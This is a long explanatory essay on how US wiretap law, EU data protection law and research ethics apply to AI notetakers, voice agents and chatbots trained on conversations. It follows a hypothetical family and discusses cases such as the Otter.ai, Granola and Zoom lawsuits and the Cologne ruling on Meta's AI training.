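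Suppose Alice's family has its argument on a video call instead of in a group chat, and Alice runs an AI notetaker, which transcribes and summarises what everyone says. Ben and Carla don't know it is running.

### The federal rule

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a phone call, a spoken conversation or an electronic message. The Act's section *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (U.S. Code, 2023) also bans using the contents of an illegal interception if the person knows, or has reason to know, that they were obtained that way. Offenders face up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for damages.

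These bans don't apply if the person intercepting is a party to the conversation, or if one party agreed beforehand. Alice is a party, so her agreement is normally enough. The Justice Department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* explains that consent can also be implied. Someone who hears a warning and keeps talking may therefore have agreed without saying so.

One-party consent fails if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong the victim can sue over). If Alice recorded Ben to blackmail him, her own consent would not protect her. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Ninth Circuit requires a wrongful purpose beyond the interception itself. Blackmail is such a purpose, but recording someone secretly is not enough on its own. Training an AI on the call could be a further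 purpose, since it happens afterward and doesn't help Alice take notes. A plaintiff would still have to show that the training is itself a crime or a tort.

### California's three sections

The California Invasion of Privacy Act has three sections that matter for AI tools, and they cover different situations.

| Section | What it prohibits | Must the conversation be confidential? | Can someone taking part break it? |
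|---|---|---|---|
| 631 | Tapping a phone line; learning the contents of a message in transit without everyone's consent; using what was learned; helping someone else do any of this | No | Not by listening, but possibly by helping an outsider |
| 632 | Using a device to eavesdrop on or record a conversation without everyone's consent, in person or by phone | Yes | Yes |
| 632.7 | Intentionally recording a call that involves a mobile or cordless phone without everyone's consent | No | Yes |

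Under section 632, a conversation is confidential if someone in it can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing or recording it. That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned a call to a Domino's pizza restaurant that ConverseNow's AI assistant had answered. The company argued that nobody has a privacy interest in pizza toppings, but the judge let the claim go ahead because the caller had also given her name, address and credit card details.

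Section 632.7 has no such condition. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that it applies to people on the call as well as to eavesdroppers (Wohl, Stover and Hubert, 2021, *California Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement of Two-Party Consent to Record Telephone Calls*). But it covers only calls between the kinds of telephone it lists (California Penal Code, *Section 632.7*, 2023). If Alice's family members all join from laptops, it probably doesn't cover them, and Ben and Carla would have to rely on the other two sections.

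### A tape recorder or a second listener

Section 631 doesn't stop people from listening to their own conversations, so a vendor can avoid it by showing that its software is just a tool Alice uses to take notes. If the vendor is an outsider who listens in, it needs consent from Ben and Carla as well as Alice.

Judges usually start from two California cases, which the court in *Taylor* summarises. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. He hadn't broken section 631, because the other person on the call knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen secretly to her call with her former husband. The former husband had a valid claim against the listener, even though the woman had invited them. The California Supreme Court distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting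 an unannounced second listener, human or mechanical, hear it live.

An AI notetaker resembles both a participant's tape recorder and an outside listener. Alice starts it, as Rogers's opponent started his tape recorder, but it sends the conversation to a company while people are still talking. Judges have developed two competing tests to decide which comparison fits.

Under the extension test, the vendor is an extension of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. The leading example, *Graham v. Noom* (2021), concerned software that let a weight-loss company replay visitors' clicks and keystrokes on its website. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software company itself used the data, so the judge compared its product to a tape recorder.

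Under the capability test, the vendor is an outsider if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) favoured this test because section 631 prohibits learning the contents of a message and, separately, using them. If a company became an outsider only by using what it learned, the ban on learning would be largely redundant. The judge also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the second listener planned to do with the information.

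*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the capability test to a large AI vendor. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of businesses that used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers or assist human staff. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Google argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its model on the calls. The judge refused to dismiss the case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) advises other companies that the mere ability to use the calls may be enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss.

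The stage at which a judge rules matters in almost every AI recording case. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so a company that loses this argument may still win the case.

### Why training matters to the answer

The two tests give the same result when a vendor trains AI on recorded calls, and also when a vendor can do nothing with the recordings except return them to the customer.

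| What the vendor does with the conversation | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Stores it for the customer and cannot use it for anything else | Tool | Tool |
| Could use it for its own products, but doesn't | Tool | Outsider |
| Trains its own models on it | Outsider | Outsider |

Training is also the easiest evidence of capability for plaintiffs to find, because vendors often advertise it. ConverseNow's website described a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations a month. In a suit against Salesforce over its chat software, a judge accepted the capability test but rejected the first complaint because it didn't show that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to its customer. The claim survived after the plaintiffs added details of how Salesforce trained its AI on the chats.

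A serious problem with the capability test is that almost any company that processes speech on its own servers could use that speech for something else. In a case about Amazon's call-centre service, one of the judge's reasons was that there was no evidence the service was incapable of other uses. If plaintiffs don't have to show more than that, a vendor that keeps its promise not to train is treated like one that trains on everything. The extension test is better for a vendor that keeps such a promise, but it requires people on a call to prove what happened to the recording afterwards, which is hard because they rarely know.

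A vendor that wins this argument may also create a problem for its customer. If the notetaker counts only as a tape recorder that Alice used, then Alice made the recording, and section 632 required her to get Ben's and Carla's consent if the call was confidential.

Training can have almost the opposite significance under federal law. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), a patient sued over calls to dental clinics that RingCentral, a telephone company, had transcribed and analysed with AI. The federal Act excludes interceptions by communications providers in the ordinary course of their business. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that the judge in Illinois considered AI analysis essential to what RingCentral sold. According to Inside Class Actions, the judge also treated refining the AI with call data as "at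 minimum incidental" to the service. The judge dismissed the case in January 2026, and the patient filed an amended complaint in February.

That reasoning favours vendors, since any company could make training part of its ordinary business by advertising a service that learns. It may help notetaker companies less than it helped RingCentral, which carried the calls as well as analysing them.

### Notetakers in meetings

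The first major notetaker lawsuit concerns Otter.ai, whose bot appears as an attendee in Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams meetings. NHPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025) reports that Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued in August 2025 after allegedly discovering that Otter had recorded a confidential conversation. Others also sued, and the court combined four suits into one. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, the plaintiffs attended meetings but had no Otter accounts, which puts them in Ben and Carla's position.

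The plaintiffs suing Otter allege that its software joins meetings automatically, takes screenshots, makes voiceprints (numerical profiles of people's voices) to recognise speakers in later meetings, and uses the recordings for training. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Otter tells customers in its privacy policy to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". The plaintiffs object that the company has buried this duty in a document that few people in meetings ever see. They add that the policy allows Otter to keep data for as long as its purposes require, and that one of those purposes, training, has no obvious end.

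Otter replied that it only provides a service at the account holder's direction and that nobody had suffered a concrete injury. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed under the federal Act, the California Act and Illinois's biometric law. On the California claim, Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs could argue Otter was an eavesdropper rather than just the host's tool, because they had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations and used them to develop its own machine-learning models.

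Judge Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had hacked into participants' computers, and she found that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). She allowed them to amend the complaint. Being in a recorded meeting therefore isn't always enough to support a claim, and plaintiffs may have to say what made their conversation private.

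*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed on 30 July 2026, concerns a notetaker that doesn't appear in the meeting but transcribes the sound from its customer's microphone and speakers live. The plaintiff, who lives in Florida and never used Granola, alleges that another attendee's copy captured her words. Her complaint quotes the company's advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to warn people, but both are off by default.

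The plaintiff also alleges that Granola trains on anonymised meeting data by default under some subscription plans. Customers can opt out, but Bleicher and Landis (2026) note in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that people in the meeting without a Granola account can't. A customer's opt-out may also come too late to protect them, because Granola says it can't guarantee that it didn't use the data before the customer changed the setting, and it acknowledges that nobody can extract data from a model after training.

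Granola's federal position looks stronger than its California one. Its customer agreed to the transcription, so the federal claim depends on the exception for crimes and torts, and most of the wrongs the complaint alleges are the recording itself. Under California's section 631, the customer's consent doesn't cover the other participants. Granola says it doesn't save audio, which might help it argue that it makes no recording, but section 631 prohibits learning the contents of a conversation in transit even if nobody records it. Barnes & Thornburg, writing the day before news of the Otter ruling, predicted that a loss for Otter would be a very bad sign for Granola, since Otter's bot is at least visible. At that point, Granola had not responded to the substance of the claims.

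### Voice agents and built-in assistants

In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, also filed in July 2026, a Californian alleges that she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and that SoundHound's AI agent answered. The agent allegedly transcribed the call, collected her name and card details, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but she objects that it didn't mention an AI company receiving the call and using it for its own purposes.

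As evidence against SoundHound, she cites its privacy policy, which says the company uses conversations to improve its services. That use may be enough to make it an outsider under either test. But she is unlikely to have read the policy, since she didn't know the company was on the line. She is suing under all three California sections and makes no federal claim. Bleicher and Landis think she probably did this to stay in state court, where it can be easier to show the kind of harm needed to sue. In October 2026 they still described her case and the Granola case only from the complaints.

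In July 2026, a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google* because the plaintiffs had not met that requirement, known as standing. The plaintiffs allege that Google switched on AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, letting its Gemini model analyse private communications without consent. According to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), the complaint dates the change to around 10 October 2025. The judge found that the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed or explained how they had been harmed. They also couldn't ask for an order against Google, because they could turn the features off themselves. They have since amended their complaint.

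The point about turning the features off makes sense only for account holders. If Carla uses another email service and writes to Alice's Gmail address, she can't turn them off. She might have a better argument than Alice for a court order, but she would find it even harder to show what Gemini did with her message.

### Voiceprints under Illinois law

Illinois's biometric law requires a company to get written permission from each person whose voiceprint it collects, so a meeting host can't agree for everyone else. The requirement applies whether the vendor is a tool or an outsider.

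In September 2026, Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant sued Zoom under this law over AI Companion, its transcription and summary tool. In *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, Richards (2026) reports their allegations that Zoom distinguishes speakers by comparing profiles of their voices and leaves consent to meeting hosts. In a test meeting that the plaintiffs recorded, guests without accounts saw only a message that AI Companion was on. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The case had not settled as of 30 September.

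Clayton Zellmer's claim failed because his face signature could not identify him, and the plaintiffs probably meant their test to address that problem. They fed the meeting audio into Scribe, a Zoom product for developers, together with short unlabelled voice samples they had recorded separately. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right speaker by voice alone. If so, the profiles can do more than separate one voice from another within a call. The test is only indirect evidence about AI Companion, because it relies on Zoom's reported statement that the two products use the same technology. The plaintiffs also cite a Zoom patent on storing voiceprints alongside user accounts, but a patent doesn't prove that the company built what it describes.

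Other voiceprint cases are at a similar stage. People in Illinois have sued Fireflies.ai, another notetaker company, over its speaker recognition. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, a judge also refused to dismiss a claim against Meta because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained the plaintiff's voice in a form that could identify her.

### Agreeing to be recorded and agreeing to be learned from

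Suppose Alice had told her family, "I'm recording this so I can remember what we decide," and everyone had agreed. Ben and Carla's consent would cover the recording and probably a summary. Like their posts in the family chat, it would be weak evidence that they agreed to training. The restaurant caller makes the same point about the notice she heard. Farley and Saladrigas warn companies that "this call may be recorded" may not be enough when another company analyses the call live.

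Recording law addresses training only indirectly. Section 632 requires consent to recording and doesn't mention training. Section 631 and the federal Act restrict the use of a conversation only if someone obtained it illegally. If everyone validly agreed to let the vendor capture the call, these rules give Ben no separate right to refuse training. In court, training matters mainly as evidence that a company was an outsider when it captured the words.

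Strangely, a vendor that only takes notes may lose under the capability test because it could have trained on the conversation, while one that announces its training plans to everyone has a good defence. It is also unclear whether section 631 applies if a vendor lawfully captures a call as a tool and decides a year later to train on its archive, since the call ended long before. A plaintiff could argue that the vendor had the capability from the beginning. Under the extension test, the vendor could answer that it was only a tool when people were speaking.

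A company could avoid much of this by asking each person before a meeting whether the software may transcribe it and, separately, whether the vendor may train on the transcript. If Carla agreed to transcription but not training, Alice would still get her notes. The vendor would have to ask before training began, and it shouldn't treat staying in the meeting as agreement, particularly at work.

### People who were only mentioned, and chats that are already old

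California's rule that all parties must consent doesn't protect Dev if the family discusses his illness on the call, because he isn't a party to it. The federal Act's definition of an "aggrieved person", in the text published by GovInfo, covers parties and anyone "against whom the interception was directed". Dev would fit the second group if someone had recorded the call to find out about him, but Alice's purpose was to record a quarrel. Esha has an even weaker claim to protection, since the call never mentions her.

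The neighbour on the balcony did speak, but a microphone picked her up by accident, and both laws require intent. Section 632 also excludes conversations that people should expect others to overhear, which may include one on a balcony. She would have a better argument if someone had left a recorder running to capture what she said.

Ben's position depends mostly on timing. California protects text messages as well as calls, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the wiretap law prohibits outsiders from reading them "while the messages are in transit". Alice had received the family chat messages days before she pasted them. She was repeating a conversation afterwards, like the man who played his tape to other people. Her request to the chatbot was a new communication, and Ben wasn't a party to it.

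Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, reports that courts are considering wiretap claims against ChatGPT and Grok similar to those in the Otter case. Even if judges decide that a chatbot company can count as eavesdropping on its users' conversations, the claim would most naturally belong to the users who typed them. Ben might have a claim if an assistant built into a messaging app read his messages as they arrived. But if Alice copies them into a chatbot a week later, this law gives him almost no protection, even if the vendor trains on the same words.

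## European data protection law: grounds other than consent

Recording laws mostly concern the act of capturing a conversation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also governs what a company does with the record afterwards, including storing it, letting staff read it and training a model on it. If Alice's family lives in the EU, the vendor needs a lawful ground for using information about Dev as well as about Alice.

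### Data about Dev that Carla supplied

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whoever supplied it. Carla's message about Dev is therefore his personal data, even though Carla wrote it and Alice pasted it into the chatbot. The message is also Carla's personal data, because it shows what she told her relatives. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, accepted in *Nowak* (2017) that the same information can relate to several people. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed, and the court held that the examiner's comments were information about both him and the examiner.

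Esha is a harder case, because the chat never mentions her. In *OT* (2022), the court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption rule that led to some officials' partners being named online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, even though nobody had stated the orientation. Carla's message similarly reveals something about the health of any sister Dev has. But it is Esha's personal data only if someone can identify her from it. A relative could easily do that, but a vendor perhaps could not.

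A company needs at least one of six grounds for each use of personal data. Consent is one, but it must come from the person the data is about, so Alice can't consent for Dev by accepting the terms. A contract can also be a ground, but only for data about a party to it, and Dev has no contract with the vendor. Three others, which cover legal obligations, emergencies that threaten someone's life, and public tasks, rarely fit commercial training, so the company usually has to rely on the sixth, its legitimate interests.

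### Why Alice may be exempt and the vendor is not

The GDPR does not apply to what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Two Court of Justice rulings on the same exemption in an earlier law show what it covers.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish had put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues without asking them, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The EU Court of Justice held that the household exemption covers private and family life, but not publishing people's details on the internet for an unlimited audience. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had put up a camera after attacks on his home. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and the court held that the exemption did not apply. It added that protecting his family and property could still count as a legitimate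 interest, so he might have been allowed to film.

Alice is probably exempt because she sent the chat to one company and wanted to calm an argument at home. The exemption would not apply if she posted the messages on a public forum, or if she were a manager pasting in an employee's emails.

The vendor can't rely on Alice's exemption, because the GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. The vendor also can't easily pass its duties to Alice through its terms. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. In its 2024 report, the taskforce wrote that a company offering a public chatbot should assume people will sooner or later type in personal data, and can't defend itself by arguing that its terms prohibited this. Christakis relies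 on the same report in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* when he criticises vendors that warn users not to share secrets but design products that invite them to.

The taskforce also treated answering a prompt and training on it as separate uses, each needing its own legal ground. It said companies must clearly tell users about the training, and that regulators consider this information when assessing whether the training is lawful. It did not say what companies should tell the people users write about.

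### The three steps of the legitimate-interests test

A company can rely on legitimate interests if it has a lawful interest, needs to use the data to pursue it, and finds that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB explained in Opinion 28/2024 how to apply these conditions to AI models.

Most vendors can easily meet the first step, which is to have a legitimate interest. The EDPB requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and gives developing a conversational assistant as an example. In *KNLTB* (2024), a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is lawful.

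The second step, necessity, is more demanding. The EDPB asks whether the company could achieve the same aim less intrusively or with less personal data. The Court of Justice pointed out that the tennis association could have asked its members first. A vendor can ask Alice but usually can't ask Dev. It can still remove his diagnosis, which a model doesn't need to learn how families argue. The vendor may have a better case for keeping Ben and Carla's messages with the names changed, because a model can learn little from an argument with half the words missing.

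The third step is to weigh the company's interest against the effects on the people in the data. The EDPB considers what those people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the setting the data came from, and whether they know the company could obtain it. Carla could expect her relatives to read her message. Dev has no relationship with the vendor and may not know the message exists. This part of the test closely resembles contextual integrity, although the outcome depends on whose interests weigh more, not on which norm applies.

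A company can strengthen its case by reducing the effects on the people whose data it uses. The EDPB suggests replacing personal details with invented ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. But the opinion is little help with Dev's diagnosis, because it leaves out the special rules for health data. It also leaves out the rules on whether a company may reuse data for a new purpose, which matter for every chat that Alice started to get advice.

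### What the Cologne court decided about Meta

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Case documents published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, show that Meta also planned to use those people's conversations with its AI. The association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, a result that the law firm Freshfields (2025) considers convincing.

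The court went through the same three steps. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, it accepted Meta's purpose and found no less intrusive method that would work equally well, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. It then found that Meta's interest prevailed, partly because users had known about the plan since 2024 and could object. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* adds that the court gave weight to the EU's stated aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI.

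The court also considered people who appear in someone else's post. They can't make the post private or use the account holder's objection form. BDK Advokati report that the court allowed training on their data too, treating the intrusion on them as relatively slight. This part of the ruling is the closest to Dev's situation, though still not very close.

| | Public post in the Cologne case | Family message pasted into a chatbot |
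|---|---|---|
| Audience before training | Anyone, often including search engines | A few relatives |
| Advance notice | Meta informed its users and announced the plan publicly | The vendor informs Alice through its terms |
| Way to prevent training | The person who posted can object or make the post private | Alice can change a setting in her account |
| What Dev could do on his own | Find the post and ask his friend to remove it | Very little, unless Alice tells him |

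The court's view that the intrusion was slight makes most sense for information that anyone could already read. The Hamburg regulator had objections even for public posts. At the hearing, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), it argued that posts visible only after logging in are not really public, and that nobody writing years ago could have foreseen AI training. It also doubted that Meta deserved much credit for removing details such as credit card numbers, since Meta did not need them. The same objection might apply to a vendor that deletes Dev's surname.

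Courts have been stricter when a company received information about outsiders from its users. Digital Watch's *Meta data processing ruled unlawful in Germany* reports that a Berlin court found no valid ground for Facebook's "Find Friends" feature to process data about people who had never joined. Neither the users' consent nor Meta's interests were enough, and the outsiders had no reason to expect Facebook to store their details. Reed Smith's *IT and Data Protection Newsletter Germany Issue 3 2025* (2025) describes a Dresden case in which someone uploaded a photo of a badly parked car, with a passenger visible, to an app for reporting parking offences. The court held that reporting the car did not require the passenger's image, and awarded the passenger €100.

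The passenger is like the neighbour on Alice's voice note, whose voice adds nothing to the advice. "Find Friends" is more like the pasted chat than a public post, because in both a user gives a company private information about people who have no account. A vendor could answer that Facebook used the details to contact or identify those people, while training hardly affects any individual. That distinction is fair for training, but not for storage and human review. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* also notes that the Cologne ruling is only preliminary and does not bind other courts.

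### Stricter rules for Dev's diagnosis

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from using health and genetic data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and a company's legitimate interests are not on the list. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has clearly made public, but Dev has neither given explicit consent nor made his diagnosis public. In *Lindqvist*, a mention of a colleague's injured foot counted as health data, so a named illness certainly does.

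In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Read strictly, this would stop a vendor from training on any part of the family chat unless it could first remove the diagnosis.

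The Cologne court avoided this result for public posts. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that users who reveal their own health information in a public post have made it public, so an exception covers them. If a post reveals someone else's, the court thought the prohibition applies only after an "activation", meaning that person asks Meta to remove the information from the post or the training set. The judges were not entirely sure about this.

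They had reason to be unsure. The idea resembles the Court of Justice's approach to search engines in *GC and Others* (2019), where a search company must deal with sensitive data in its results when the person affected asks. People can search for their own names and see what comes up, but Dev can't search a vendor's training data. If his protection begins only when he asks for it, he will probably never get it. A better reading for pasted chats would require the vendor to look for health data before training, whether or not anyone complains.

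### Notice to people who did not supply the data

Article 14 of the GDPR covers people whose data a company got from someone else. The company must tell them, normally within a month, who it is, what it will use the data for, which legal ground it relies on and where the data came from. If vendors followed this rule for everyone in every chat, Dev would not have to rely on Alice for this information.

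In practice, the vendor may have only his first name and his illness. The GDPR does not require a company to collect more information about people just so that it can identify them and comply. The vendor may also have many exchanges to check. Karnam and colleagues found family or friends in 12.8 per cent of ChatGPT exchanges, which at that rate might mean 128 million in a billion stored exchanges. A notice can also do harm. If a woman has described her violent partner to a chatbot, telling him where the vendor got the information could endanger her.

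Article 14 therefore has an exception for cases where giving notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that uses the exception must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The EDPB's taskforce thought the exception could cover data OpenAI had collected from public websites, if OpenAI met all the conditions. For data from chats, the taskforce referred to the rule for people who supply information about themselves, which fits Alice but not Dev. Regulators have so far said much more about people whose data is on public websites than about people whom users describe in private chats.

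A vendor probably qualifies for the exception for most people in Dev's position. But it made notice difficult by choosing to train on conversations that involve other people, so it has little excuse for skimping on the other protections.

### Objecting without knowing

People can object when a company relies on legitimate interests, but they must give reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Dev would have good reasons, since his illness is private and may be rare enough to identify him.

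Defenders of the legitimate-interests ground argue that it protects people like Dev better than consent does, because nobody would ever ask for his consent. This is right if the alternative is to let Alice's agreement cover everyone, since the vendor could then train on the conversation without considering Dev. The balancing test requires the vendor to weigh Dev's interests before training begins, even if he never hears of it, and regulators can check how the vendor did this.

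The argument is weaker against a rule that required Dev's own consent. A vendor that couldn't ask him would have to leave his data out, which would protect him more than any balancing would. But such a rule is too broad, because it would also exclude a remark like "my brother is visiting". Balancing lets a vendor treat the brother's visit and Dev's diagnosis differently.

But the vendor, which wants to train, does the balancing itself, at least until a regulator or court steps in. It will usually cite the right to object as one of its safeguards, as Meta successfully did. That right gives almost no protection to someone who doesn't know about the training. A published notice hardly helps, because Dev has no reason to read the privacy policy of a chatbot he doesn't use. He may also find out too late. The Hamburg DPA (2025), the city's data protection authority, warned Facebook and Instagram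 users that an objection can't reverse training that has already taken place.

A fair balance would therefore give the vendor no credit for an opt-out when weighing the interests of people who can't use it. The vendor would need protections that work without their help, such as deleting other people's diagnoses, keeping chats for less time and limiting who can read them. Christakis suggests a "Sealed Mode" for health conversations, with no training and very little human access by default. This would protect Dev if Alice had used it to ask about his illness. It might not protect him if his diagnosis came up in passing in a chat about a family quarrel, so the vendor would need to check ordinary chats as well. Balancing can protect third parties better than a consent rule that nobody follows if the vendor takes measures like these, but the objection succeeds if it doesn't.

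### Requests that pull in opposite directions

Suppose Ben does find out and asks the vendor for a copy of everything it holds about him. The record contains his messages and may include Alice's explanation of why she is afraid of him. Under the GDPR, his right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, though according to the preamble this should not lead a company to refuse him all information. The vendor could give Ben his own messages and withhold what Alice wrote, but he would still learn that somebody in the family had pasted the chat. The GDPR states this limit only for copies, so it is less clear whether the vendor could also refuse to confirm that it has the record.

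In *B v General Medical Council* (2018), the Court of Appeal in Britain weighed a similar conflict under an earlier data protection law. A patient had asked for an expert report on whether his doctor should have found his cancer sooner, and the doctor objected because he was also a subject of the report. A majority ruled for the patient, rejecting the lower court's view that the weighing should start with a presumption against disclosure. Weighing the interests requires someone to look at what is in the record and what each person wants it for, which is difficult for a vendor with millions of chats.

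Deletion causes different conflicts. If Carla wants her messages gone and Alice wants to keep the advice, the vendor can leave the chat in Alice's history and remove Carla's messages from the training data. Alice has an interest in rereading her conversation, but little in the vendor's training on it. Treating the two uses separately would resolve many such disputes. A conflict can also arise if Alice deletes the chat and Ben wants the vendor to keep it as evidence for a lawsuit. The GDPR lets people ask a company to keep data they need for a legal claim, but Ben would have to ask before the vendor erased the data.

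Deleting a chat after training may not remove its personal data from the model. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data and, in serious cases, the model.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending some of these rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI. Data with the names replaced would also no longer count as personal data for a company that can't work out whom it concerns, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

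In April 2026, national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, opposed the AI article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, business groups protested in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that mentioning legitimate interests only in the preamble would leave companies uncertain. On 21 October, the governments instead agreed on a position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although Germany's complaints were partly about other matters, such as the lack of an impact assessment.

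Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. *AI* (2026), an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including data about people who were never customers. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads it more narrowly. The article refers to the existing legitimate-interests ground, so the company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. Cornelißen's reading fits that reference better, but noyb has a point about the practical effect. A company whose purpose the law names as legitimate would start that weighing with an advantage, and Dev would not be there to argue the other side.

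The safeguards would also add little for him. The Commission's draft included an unconditional right to object. According to noyb, the governments' text refers to the ordinary right to object and to companies' general duty to comply, both of which already apply. Either version would help only people who knew about the training.

The proposal on health data would matter more. Cornelißen explains that companies would be allowed to have such data in a training set if they had not collected it deliberately. They would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in the model's answers or reaching others. This would give vendors an exception they now lack for Dev's diagnosis, in return for a duty that doesn't depend on him. The scope of the exception would depend largely on the meaning of "incidental". A vendor that advertises its chatbot for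 health advice would struggle to argue that it collected the diagnoses in its chats incidentally. The proposal would also need to specify how thoroughly vendors must search, since they could otherwise avoid the duty to delete by not searching.

The governments kept the present definition of personal data but revived part of the Commission's idea in a separate article on replacing names. If a vendor replaced the names in the family's chat and passed it to another developer that couldn't identify anyone, the second developer would not be handling personal data. A contractor working on the vendor's behalf would still have to follow the GDPR. Companies could also more easily refuse access requests they considered unfounded or excessive. Germany had earlier sought deeper cuts to people's rights to information, correction and deletion when dealing with AI companies, according to noyb's *KI* (2026).

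None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, and final negotiations can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagreed on the basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejected any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wanted real deregulation. In November 2026, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies asked lawmakers not to weaken existing rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

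## When research ethics treats a person described by others as a subject

European law gives Dev rights that he can hardly use, because he doesn't know about the chat. Research ethics partly addresses this problem by requiring a committee to consider the interests of the people in a study before it begins. In the United States, researchers and regulators have disagreed since about 2000 over whether those people include someone a volunteer merely describes.

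### The twin study in Virginia

In the summer of 1998, a man opened an envelope addressed to his college-age daughter and found a questionnaire from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) for a long-running study of twins. According to Relias Media's *Are third parties due protection?*, it included sensitive questions about her, her twin and her father. Van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues (2026), in *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*, add that one question reportedly asked whether he suffered from depression.

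The father complained to the federal Office for Protection from Research Risks that he had never consented. The office found that the university's ethics board should have considered the risk to family members. It also accepted his claim that the study had violated his privacy, according to the American Society of Human Genetics' *Family Medical History and Privacy Advisory Statement* (2000).

On 11 January 2000, the office suspended all research with human subjects at VCU. It cited administrative failings at the ethics board and identified no case in which a study had harmed a participant. VCU News' *OHRP lifts restrictions on human subjects research at VCU* (2000) reports that the suspension ended on 31 January, but no existing study could resume until an outside board had reviewed it again. The last restrictions ended in December.

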